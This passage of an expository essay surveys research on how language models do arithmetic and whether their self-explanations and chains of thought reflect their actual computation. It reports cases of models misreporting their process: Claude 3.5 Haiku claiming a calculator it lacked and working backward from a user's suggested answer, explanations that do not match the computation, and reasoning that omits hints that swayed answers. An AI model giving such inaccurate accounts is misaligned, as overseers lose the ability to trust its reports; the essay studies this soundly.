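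Such errors suggested to faul_sname that models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements, and often do it much better. The writer who proposed the thought experiments about alien text and brain scans concluded nearly the opposite, that a model and a distracted person make similar errors because they happen to be about equally good at the task. Since there are many ways to get something wrong, two systems can do equally badly for unrelated reasons.

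The transcript is weak evidence for either side. Another reader pointed out that a more human mistake would be 0.6, the result of forgetting the swap and dividing 3 by 5. The second 1.0 is also hard to interpret, because the transcript already contained a wrong answer by then. A good predictor could infer that the interpreter was faulty, or that a person had made up the transcript, and predict the same wrong answer again. faul_sname replied that this was only a quick demonstration, and that the idea had come mostly from training a small model to play chess through Python transcripts, where it tended to get the pieces' positions wrong after unusual moves or in long games.

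faul_sname suggested testing the idea by training both people and a transformer to predict the same partly predictable sequence, then comparing their errors. The people should guess quickly, since asking them for careful probabilities would make them stop and reason. The other writer doubted that comparing errors could ever be convincing without also studying the mechanisms behind them.

The proposed experiment could tell us more if it compared errors as well as scores. Suppose people and the model both tend to answer 0.6 after a swap, and do so more often when the swap is further back. A common cause would then be more likely than if they only got the same number of questions right. But a model trained on human text may have learned to predict people's mistakes, so the experiment should use sequences of a kind that nobody has written about. Even then, two different mechanisms could share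 a weakness, such as losing track of earlier information.

Researchers could also test the network by intervening on it. If it stores the current value of *a* and uses it in the division, changing that stored value from 5 to 6 should change the network's answer from 1.67 to 2. For people, researchers would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as response times like those Sternberg measured.

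### Odd mistakes by assistants

Chatbots make some mistakes that seem strange for anyone with their other abilities. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), researchers asked on X whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and the simple question spread widely that July. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral AI all chose 9.11.

Some language models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A person could make the same mistake by reading the digits after the point as the whole numbers 11 and 9, but it is odd in models that could also do much harder mathematics. One possible cause is that 9.11 does come after 9.9 in some texts. 16x Eval, a tool for testing models, gives the examples of software versions and numbered chapters.

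Newer models generally answer this question correctly. In a mid-2026 test by Opper, an AI software company, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered that 9.11 is not bigger. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Nova Lite also answered correctly in another Opper test. But the question has been famous since 2024, so the answer may have been in the newer models' training data. Less familiar pairs, such as 7.8 and 7.12, would better test whether the underlying problem is gone.

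It is less clear whether current models still make two other mistakes. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues still listed miscounting the R's in "strawberry" as a typical error, but they didn't say which models made it. An obvious possible cause is that a network receives tokens rather than letters and has to learn how each token is spelled. They also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The Assistant confirmed in its written reasoning that this was correct, but began its reply by saying it was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Other researchers have found similar reversals in several assistants, but those findings don't establish whether the newest models still make them.

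Marks and colleagues argue that such errors are compatible with the network portraying a human-like character. The network probably miscounts letters because it lacks the knowledge to count them correctly, and its answer is still an attempt to portray the Assistant. Similarly, an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water may have a character state the wrong figure. Errors would count against this view only if the words served some other purpose, such as hiding a coded message in the digits.

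The Assistant's reversal over 3 + 5 = 8 can't have been due to ignorance, because its reasoning already contained the correct answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network models the character in conflicting ways, both as knowledgeable and as likely to say "No" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the network to an actor given inconsistent stage directions.

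A limit in the network's abilities could explain almost any mistake, so that explanation needs to be tested. If the network can't count the letters in a word, it should fail whether it is writing as the Assistant, a spelling teacher or a computer program. If it succeeds for some speakers, the mistake comes from how it portrays the Assistant, not from a lack of ability.

A network that fails consistently may still have the information it needs to answer correctly. *The Shape of Addition* also describes a method that uses probes to check each digit Qwen3-4B writes and replaces those that don't fit the column sum and estimated carry. It corrected about 30 per cent of the wrong digits and left 98 per cent of the right ones unchanged. The probes may have done some of the arithmetic themselves. But if they mostly read information already in the network, then the network often wrote the wrong digit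 despite having the information for the right one.

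## What models say when asked how they got an answer

A model's mistakes are only indirect evidence of its method, so researchers have also asked models how they reached their answers. The best-known case involves the sum that Anthropic's researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The carried 1

The researchers asked for 36 + 59 in one word, and the Assistant answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 for the tens.

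They also made an attribution graph for the 95 in this conversation. It contained the same groups of features as the graph for the bare sum. Those groups combine a rough estimate with an exact last digit and don't include a carried 1. The explanation is right that 6 and 9 determine the final 5, but apparently wrong about how the network computed the tens digit.

The researchers think this happens because the network learned to explain and to calculate in different ways. It learned to explain sums by predicting explanations that people had written, which usually describe the school method, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its parameters lowered the training error. Training rewarded human-sounding explanations and correct sums, but did not require the explanations to match how the network calculated.

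This account would explain the mismatch, but a single exchange can't confirm it. The graph covers only the computation that produced "95". The network produced the words "carried the 1" in later forward passes, when the question and the answer were already in the text. It could have put together a textbook explanation from that text alone, or it could have drawn on its earlier activity and still used the textbook wording. Researchers would have to trace the explanation as well as the answer to find out which happened.

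### A report, a justification or a lie

Someone who asks "How did you get that?" may want working that shows the answer is right, as a teacher often does, or an account of how the answer was produced. The Assistant's reply has no faults as a justification, because column addition is a valid method and every step is correct. However, it doesn't describe how the model produced 95.

Whether the reply is true also depends on whether "I" refers to the character or the predictor. It could be true of the character, who had only said "95" until then, because it adds a new detail about that character. But it is false of the predictor, and someone deciding whether to trust the software needs a true statement about the predictor.

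A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else and intends to mislead. Nobody has shown that the network had a usable description of its two pathways that the Assistant withheld. It would be some evidence of a lie if the Assistant described the pathways correctly in one setting and denied them in another where it had something to gain.

A more specific question would be harder for a model to answer with a justification. For example, researchers could ask whether the model had a rough estimate of the sum before it computed the last digit. Describing column addition wouldn't answer that question, although the model could still give whatever reply a person would be likely to give.

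### Explanations that predict behaviour

Most tests of self-explanations check whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, without looking inside the network. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for a judgement and an explanation of it. One such judgement was whether a patient had heart disease. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different person, once with the explanation and once without it.

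Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation scores 30 per cent, because it has added 9 of the 30 missing points. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models' explanations scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

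Some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained its choice by the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. In 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

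Other studies also found that explanations can help, though the size of the benefit varies. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped both people and models predict a model's behavior, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make a small edit to a text that would change their own verdict on it. Larger models were much more likely to find an edit that worked.

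Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer in this way, even if it doesn't match the process that produced the answer. "I carried the 1" could do well by this standard, because someone who believed it would correctly expect Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 105 for 46 + 59. The explanation would fail only where carrying the 1 and the model's actual method lead to different results, such as in the kinds of mistake they cause or in what happens when researchers suppress a feature.

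These tests mostly concern Marr's top level, which is what the system computes from which inputs. A model might correctly report that a patient's age affected its diagnosis and still give a false account of the steps in between.

### Changes that models failed to notice

A more direct test is to change something inside the network and ask the model about it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activity of eight open-weight models of up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked whether anything in their computation had changed. In other runs he changed nothing and asked the same question, so that always answering yes would earn no credit.

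None of the models did better than chance. Ferrara's main measure is the probability that a model's answer indicates a change more strongly after an altered run than after an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007.

The networks did contain information about whether a run had been altered. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, a probe distinguished altered from unaltered runs with accuracies of 75 and 95.8 per cent. A model that he had trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, although the changes used in the test had not appeared in its training. One model without this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same answer when asked about a change, but expressed less confidence in it after a real one.

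This result fits the idea that a network can have information about its own activity without having learned to put it into words, but it doesn't show that larger models have the same limitation. Ferrara built on earlier experiments in which a large model sometimes detected that researchers had injected a concept into its activity, and occasionally named the concept. A model that misses an artificial disturbance might also still describe its normal processing correctly, because such disturbances are unusual.

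### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves inaccurately because nothing in training rewards accurate explanations, developers could add that reward. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to give explanations that matched the results of interpretability experiments.

In the first of three tasks, the model received a direction from a network's activity and had to describe the kind of text that activates it, such as city names. In the second, it had to predict the effect of activation patching. For example, a network completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", and the model has to say whether the answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced with activity from a sentence about Rome. In the third, a multiple-choice question included a hint such as "Hint: A", and the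 model had to say how the network's answer would change without the hint.

The researchers compared models trained to explain a copy of themselves with models trained to explain a different network. On the second and third tasks, the network to be explained was Qwen3-8B:

| Model giving the explanation | Patching: exactly right | Hint removal: exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
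| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it would change the answer in about half.

The first task was to explain Llama 3.1 8B. A copy of Llama trained for the task scored 76 out of 100 for its descriptions of new features, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B. The copy also learned faster, reaching 71 per cent of its final score with 0.8 per cent of the training data, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own final score with the same share.

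Li and colleagues take these results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that other models lack. But the older Llama 3 8B did as well on the first task as the copy of the network itself, scoring 77. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did poorly until the researchers trained a translation between its activity and the smaller network's. The advantage on this task therefore seems to come from having similar internal representations, which a closely related model can also have.

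This set-up also differs from ordinary self-explanation. The model being trained starts as a copy of the network it explains, but only the copy changes during training, so the trained model describes what it used to be. In the first two tasks, it also receives the relevant activity as an input, so it doesn't have to find it in its own workings.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for privileged access in more varied behaviour and found none. They used an AI agent to find unexpected responses and then edit the prompts to discover what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, apparently because two quantities were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the quantities "a" and "b".

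The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own responses. The models improved, even on types of prompt they had not trained on. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. Li and colleagues compared nearly the same models, so the results probably differ more because of the tasks. A model may have an advantage when the question concerns a particular hint or piece of activity, but not when the cause could be anything in a long conversation.

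Training on open-ended explanations, which are closer to what users ask for, gave mixed results. The resulting explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong.

### Accurate reports without training on reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), Qwen3-32B's self-reports became accurate although the researchers never trained it to give them. They invented preferences for 100 characters, giving each character a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care about the noise and price of a washing machine. The researchers showed the model only pairs of options and the character's choice, which was the option with the higher weighted total.

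In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute when it chose for that character. They compared its reply with the weights they inferred from its choices. Because the weights were random, the model couldn't answer accurately by repeating what people usually want from a washing machine.

The model learned to choose well before it could accurately describe how it chose. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, where 1 is a perfect match, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its choices. By step 3,000, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. So learning to do something can improve a model's account of it, even if the two abilities begin separately. This qualifies the explanation of the carried 1, which depends on the two abilities remaining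 separate.

A model's report might accurately describe its behaviour even if a different process produced the report. Atkinson and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness, meaning that a report matches the behaviour, from grounding, which requires the same process to produce the report and the behaviour. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

To test for grounding, they froze the versions of the model from steps 1,000 and 3,000, added a small set of new parameters to each, and trained only these parameters on one new character's choices. They repeated this to get 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported its weights accurately.

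For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the new parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports. If both came from the same stored preferences, the two patterns should be alike. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Contributions to the reports peaked at layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Contributions to the choices peaked at layer 38 in the accurate models and at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

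This suggests that the inaccurate models stored the preferences too late in the network for the layers that produce reports to use them. In another experiment that supports this idea, Qwen3-14B gave poor reports when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but much better ones when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

They also switched on only the new parameters that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer of them than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is better evidence of a common cause than the similarity scores, which only estimate what an intervention would do.

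The similarity test can't yet show whether a particular model is introspecting, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might have produced the right report in an unrelated way. Their task is also simple, and models have to report only five weights, not a method. A model could correctly report that Gregor Samsa hates noise without being able to say how it combined the noise with the price.

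### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Training can change how a model behaves, so an accurate explanation may become outdated. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answers would change without a hint. The explanations used for training were correct for the model's original behaviour, but the training also changed some of that behaviour. The model could then either repeat the explanations it had learned or describe its new behaviour.

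The model's explanations mostly described its new behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time on questions about hints, 82 per cent on moral judgements of people's stories and 63 per cent on refusals of requests. This happened only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, its explanations matched the old behaviour better.

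The explanations also extended to new behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense questions about fictitious subjects, without training it to explain those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5 per cent of these questions, and for 79.8 per cent of nonsense questions it hadn't seen.

They then copied activity between prompts to test whether answers and explanations depended on the same parts of the computation. Changes that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. In the model whose explanations had not kept up, the correlation was 0.527. The gap between the two is more informative than the 0.89 alone, because some positions in a text probably affect almost anything the network writes next.

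These results come from models that were trained and tested on one kind of question at a time. They show that an explanation can be more than a memorised description, but they do not show that a model trained to explain how hints influence its answers would explain its arithmetic any better.

### What would falsify a shared cause

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks what evidence would show that an explanation reuses the computation behind the answer, and which controls that evidence has to survive. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Reading this made the three main models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the expert in 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases.

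These explanations are poor reports because they never mention the expert, but the network might still use information about the expert while writing them. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for this information inside the network and tested whether changing it affected the start of the explanation.

In Llama 3.2 3B, he found directions in the activity that encoded the expert's choice very well, with an *R*² of about 0.95. Removing them had a small but clear effect on the explanation, larger than the effect of removing random directions of a similar kind. This is only limited evidence that the explanation used the expert's choice, because most of the effect may have had nothing to do with that choice. When he used the same procedure to fit directions to data with scrambled labels for the expert's choice, removing those directions produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect.

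A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed one of the tests, but the change to its activity was roughly three times as large as in one control and twelve times as large as in the other. This difference in size might explain the result.

Eftekharizadeh concludes from a failed test only that a connection is "not established", because the explanation could use the information in some other form or place. That is reasonable for any one experiment, but it makes the general claim that explanations draw on the original computation very hard to refute. The narrower claim that an explanation depends on a certain direction at a certain layer can be refuted, because if it is true, changing that direction should alter the explanation more than an equally large change along a direction fitted to scrambled labels.

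### When an account is evidence about a mechanism

A model's account of how it got an answer supports a claim about its mechanism only if the model would be less likely to give that account when using a different mechanism. Suppose a network doing addition would describe carrying 95 per cent of the time if it carried, and 90 per cent of the time if it instead combined an estimate with a last digit. Someone who thought the two methods equally likely, and then read the network's description of carrying, should raise the probability that it carried only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

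The Assistant's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is probably weak evidence of the method it used. People describe the school method of carrying digits so often that a network trained on their writing would be likely to describe it too, however it did the sum. Researchers could check this by training one small model to carry and another to estimate, giving both the same human explanations to learn from, and comparing how they explain their answers. If the explanations were the same, they would be no evidence of which method each model used.

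If Claude 3.5 Haiku had said that it combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5, the reply would have been hard to explain as an imitation of schoolbooks. The same reply from a newer model would be weaker evidence that the model was reporting its own computation, because its training data may include articles about how Claude adds. The random preferences in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment avoid this problem because no text describes them.

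Trained self-explanations can be useful evidence for the kinds of questions where researchers have checked them against experiments. Li and colleagues' patching task comes closest to what the addition case requires. A model trained this way might learn to predict that suppressing its features for a number ending in 6 would change its answer from 95 to 98, as happened when researchers tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That prediction would be much stronger evidence than a description of carrying, because column addition gives no reason to expect the change and an experiment can test the prediction.

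## When written-out steps are part of the computation

When a model explains 36 + 59 after answering, the explanation can't change the 95 it has already written. If the model instead writes its working first, as a chain of thought, each token of that working becomes input to later forward passes. Suppose the network writes "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1". When it reaches the tens column, attention can retrieve the 1 from the text, and the network only has to add 3, 5 and 1. The written 1 serves as the carry, even if no forward pass would have produced one internally. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) makes the more general point that the architecture has no memory that a calculation can update as it proceeds, but intermediate tokens can supply one.

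The network doesn't have to use the steps it has written. It could work out the tens digit from the original numbers without using the written "carry 1", and that step would then have no more effect on the answer than an explanation written after it. Researchers can test this by changing a written step and checking whether the rest of the calculation changes with it.

### Changing a carry on the page

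In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write out long multiplication. Without written steps, the model had difficulty once both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones. When it wrote out the steps, it was almost always right.

In one example, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The first product, 3 × 7 = 21, leaves a carry of 2. When the researchers changed this written 2 to a 4, the model wrote 59,471, the result of long multiplication with the wrong carry, instead of 59,451. The words around the numbers mattered much less, since models trained on steps with words such as "carry" removed did about as well.

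Some written carries had no such effect. In a step that multiplied 7,967 by 1,000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next written digit changed, but the step's result did not, apparently because the model had learned to copy a number when multiplying it by 1. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason interventions failed in multiplication.

The experiment shows that written values can work like a carried digit in arithmetic. It gives little evidence of how often they do so in a general chatbot, because this model was trained on one fixed procedure.

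### Three chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to examine single steps in three chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to compute the square root of 0.64, and the graph contained features for the square root of 64, which led to the 8 in the written result. When the researchers varied an answer suggested by the user, the model still computed the root as 8, though its output sometimes included second-guessing along the way.

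Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily compute. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and gave a number. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the number seems to have been a guess. Since a graph captures only part of what the network does, the researchers couldn't rule out a calculation they had missed, such as favouring certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

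In the last case, the user asked about the same cosine but added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's written steps gave a value for the cosine and then multiplied it by 5 to get the answer. The graph showed that the model had worked backward to that value from the user's answer, using the 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to get 4 / 5 = 0.8.

No one could have spotted this from the number alone, because the true cosine is about 0.76 with the angle in radians, and 0.8 is a reasonable rounding. Interventions give better evidence. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the written steps consistently led to the new one.

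The researchers chose these three prompts with a clear idea of what they might find, so the prompts don't show how common each kind of reasoning is. The graphs also can't show why the network attended to the suggested answer.

### Carries inside the network and on the page

Niall Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examines both kinds of carry in one model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The model's developers published a saved version, or checkpoint, from each stage of its post-training. The fine-tuned checkpoint learned from example answers. The preference-trained checkpoint also learned which of two answers a judge preferred. The final checkpoint then went through reinforcement learning on answers that could be checked automatically.

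The task was to add numbers of two, four or six digits. Writing out the steps raised the final checkpoint's accuracy from 86.9 to 93.1 per cent. This comparison includes only problems on which the checkpoint finished its response both with and without steps. The changes for the other two checkpoints were small enough to be due to chance.

Dalton first looked for carries in the activity of the fine-tuned and final checkpoints. At the end of the prompt, probes identified whether a column would receive a carry with 71 to 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probes did little or no better than that guess. The two checkpoints gave similar results, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have made the carry easier to read.

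Controlling the carry was much harder than reading it. Dalton used pairs of sums in which flipping one carry should change one digit and leave the rest alone. One method used training to find a part of the activity that would act as the carry when swapped between the two sums. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6 per cent) with the fine-tuned checkpoint and eight pairs (12.5 per cent) with the final one. Another method copied the activity of the eight tokens just before the column calculation and never produced the complete predicted answer on its own 64 pairs. Pushing the activity along the direction found by a probe had no measurable effect.

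Dalton warns that these failures don't show that the network has no carry. The carry might be spread over more tokens or layers than the experiments changed, or take a form that the methods can't isolate. Written reasoning may add another difficulty, because if the carry is already in the text, the model can read it again at later tokens through layers that the intervention left untouched.

### Exchanging and hiding the written steps

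Dalton then gave each checkpoint reasoning that another had written, presented as its own. All three did about equally well when given the same reasoning, and all did best with the final checkpoint's. In another test, on 100 easier problems, the fine-tuned checkpoint got 89 per cent right and the final checkpoint 91 per cent when both used the fine-tuned checkpoint's reasoning. With the final checkpoint's reasoning, they got 96 and 95 per cent right, respectively. So reinforcement learning seems to have improved the reasoning the model writes more than its ability to use that reasoning.

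Faulty reasoning could also make the models answer incorrectly. On ten of these problems, both checkpoints were right when they answered without reasoning, but the fine-tuned checkpoint's reasoning ended in a wrong answer. After reading that reasoning, the fine-tuned checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final checkpoint seven times. The text clearly influenced the answers, but a finished chain of thought already contains most of the answer, so the models may have copied the result instead of calculating it from the steps.

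To see which steps mattered, Dalton blocked later tokens from attending to one statement at a time and measured how much the network's predictions changed. With the rest of the text held fixed, hiding statements that used a carry had large effects in the preference-trained and final checkpoints. After reinforcement learning, these effects were larger than those of hiding randomly chosen statements. Hiding statements that only repeated the problem had little effect. Hiding a statement mostly affected predictions for nearby statements. It changed predictions for the next one nearly twice as much in the final checkpoint as in the fine-tuned one, but had very little effect on statements much further on.

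The result was different when the model had to write the rest of its reasoning itself. Hiding only the statement that used a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", did about as much harm as hiding a random statement. The model could probably recover the carry from the line before, where it had written something like "write 2, carry 1". Dalton therefore hid both lines, with random pairs of statements as a control:

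| Checkpoint continuing the reasoning | Correct with nothing hidden | Correct with a random pair hidden | Correct with both carry lines hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| Preference-trained | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

This is good evidence that the written carry lines matter, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning made them matter. Only the final checkpoint changed its digit in the column concerned clearly more often when the carry lines were hidden than when a random pair was. But the fine-tuned checkpoint's accuracy fell at least as much, and Dalton did not establish a difference between the two checkpoints. Hiding the carry lines also changed digits in other columns and sometimes stopped the model from finishing properly, so a missing carry can't explain all the damage. The study covers one family of models, and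 the training stages differ in data as well as method.

### When the answer settles

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, often keep writing after they could have given their final answer. For *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three such models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They left out problems that the models could answer without reasoning. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped after a single sentence. On average, that sentence came closer to the middle of the reasoning than to the end. The jump often came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the text in Gemma 4 26B, and 43 to 68 per cent of the way through in gpt-oss-20b.

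They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on difficult competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and in 95 per cent when they changed a fifth of those after it. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the first condition they also removed everything after the jump, so the model couldn't correct the altered numbers. In the second, it could still read the intact earlier steps.

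Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. That goes a little too far, because changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28 per cent of runs. An error in a later step can make the answer wrong even if the correct step would have had no effect.

How much of the written reasoning is needed also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity while they reasoned. A separate model read the written reasoning and reported whether it pointed to an answer yet. On general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, the probes could often identify the answer almost from the start, long before the separate model could. On graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the probes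 were much less accurate at first and improved as the reasoning went on.

The researchers measured the gap between how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the text got longer. A gap of 0 means each stretch of text helped both equally. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227. The models backtracked or suddenly realised something almost entirely in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a good deal, which suggests that these moments were not just imitations of human hesitation.

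An answer that a probe can read early may still change. Dalton interrupted Olmo's reasoning at many points and asked for the sum. The model often answered correctly before it had written anything, usually failed once it had begun, and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 19 per cent of the chains in any comparison had reached a correct answer that stayed correct. The dip doesn't mean that the model had lost the answer, because a request in the middle of column addition may prompt it to give a partial result. But it does show that finding an answer in the model's activity isn't enough to establish that the model has settled on it.

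### Whether the reasoning mentions what influenced it

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out something important. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint when the hint changes the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

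*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, models acknowledged the hint between 39.7 per cent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5 per cent) or to the user's opinion (53.9 per cent).

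These percentages depend partly on the scoring method. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, their overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and they agreed little more than chance would predict on hints about the user's opinion. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information in their answers, but some of the gap may exist simply because a final answer is usually a summary that leaves out much of the reasoning.

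Mentioning a hint is also a limited test, because it doesn't show whether the other steps depend on one another as the text implies. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure this second kind of faithfulness. Suppose a solution remarks that the total should be about 95, then adds the columns without referring to the remark again. If the remark still helps to predict the final answer once the column sums are known, the model has relied on something that the written argument doesn't use. Their score for a whole chain is

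*D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂),

where *D*₂ is the information that steps draw from the earlier steps that support them, and *D*₁ is the further information they draw from the rest of the earlier text. The score requires someone or something to decide first which steps support which. On mathematical and multi-step questions, hidden dependence in the final answer went with greater uncertainty but had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was right. So a correct answer at the end of a sensible argument is poor evidence that the model relied on the argument as written.

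Developers sometimes claim only that a model's written reasoning is a good reflection of what the model does afterwards, as Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.8. This is useful to someone supervising the model, and it could be true whatever process produces each sentence of the reasoning.

### Human steps from unfamiliar operations

Suppose a model writes out column addition for 36 + 59, and changing any written digit changes the later ones as the school method predicts. The written calculation then matches a child's step for step, so at this level of detail it meets Buller's standard of strong equivalence.

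A forward pass still has to produce the token after "3 + 5 + 1 =". It might do so with lookup features, with points on circles, or in some way that nobody has traced. Similarly, someone who does long multiplication on paper but uses a pocket calculator for each small product follows the school method, although the calculator finds 6 × 5 in binary. In Pylyshyn's terms, the model and the child would share an algorithm but build it from different basic operations.

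The steps may look human more because of the training text than because the calculation requires it. Zhu and colleagues also trained their model to store the result of each small multiplication in a single vector instead of writing its digits. The model solved the multiplication problems almost as often, but a reader could no longer follow the working.

Olmo's performance also suggests that it depends on familiar ways of writing. Column addition produces the units first, so someone using it should find it easy to write the answer from right to left. When Dalton asked for answers in that order, the final checkpoint's accuracy was 56.9 per cent, compared with 85.9 per cent in the usual order. The fine-tuned checkpoint's was 22.7 per cent, compared with 81.6 per cent. However, the two tests used different sums, and each mixed prompts that asked for steps with prompts that asked only for the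 answer. A fairer test would use the same sums in both orders, with the steps written out each time, and check whether the errors arise within the columns or when the model puts the digits together.

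## How different from people the internal processes are

People who add 36 and 59 in their heads often don't use the method taught in school, which has been the human standard for addition so far. Whether the network's method counts as inhuman therefore depends partly on what psychologists have found about mental arithmetic.

### Memorised facts and a sense of quantity

Brain damage can remove one numerical ability and leave another. *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain* (Dehaene, 2002) mentions a patient who couldn't tell whether 2 + 2 was 3, 4 or 5, but knew that it was less than 9. The patient had apparently lost the exact answer but kept a rough sense of its size.

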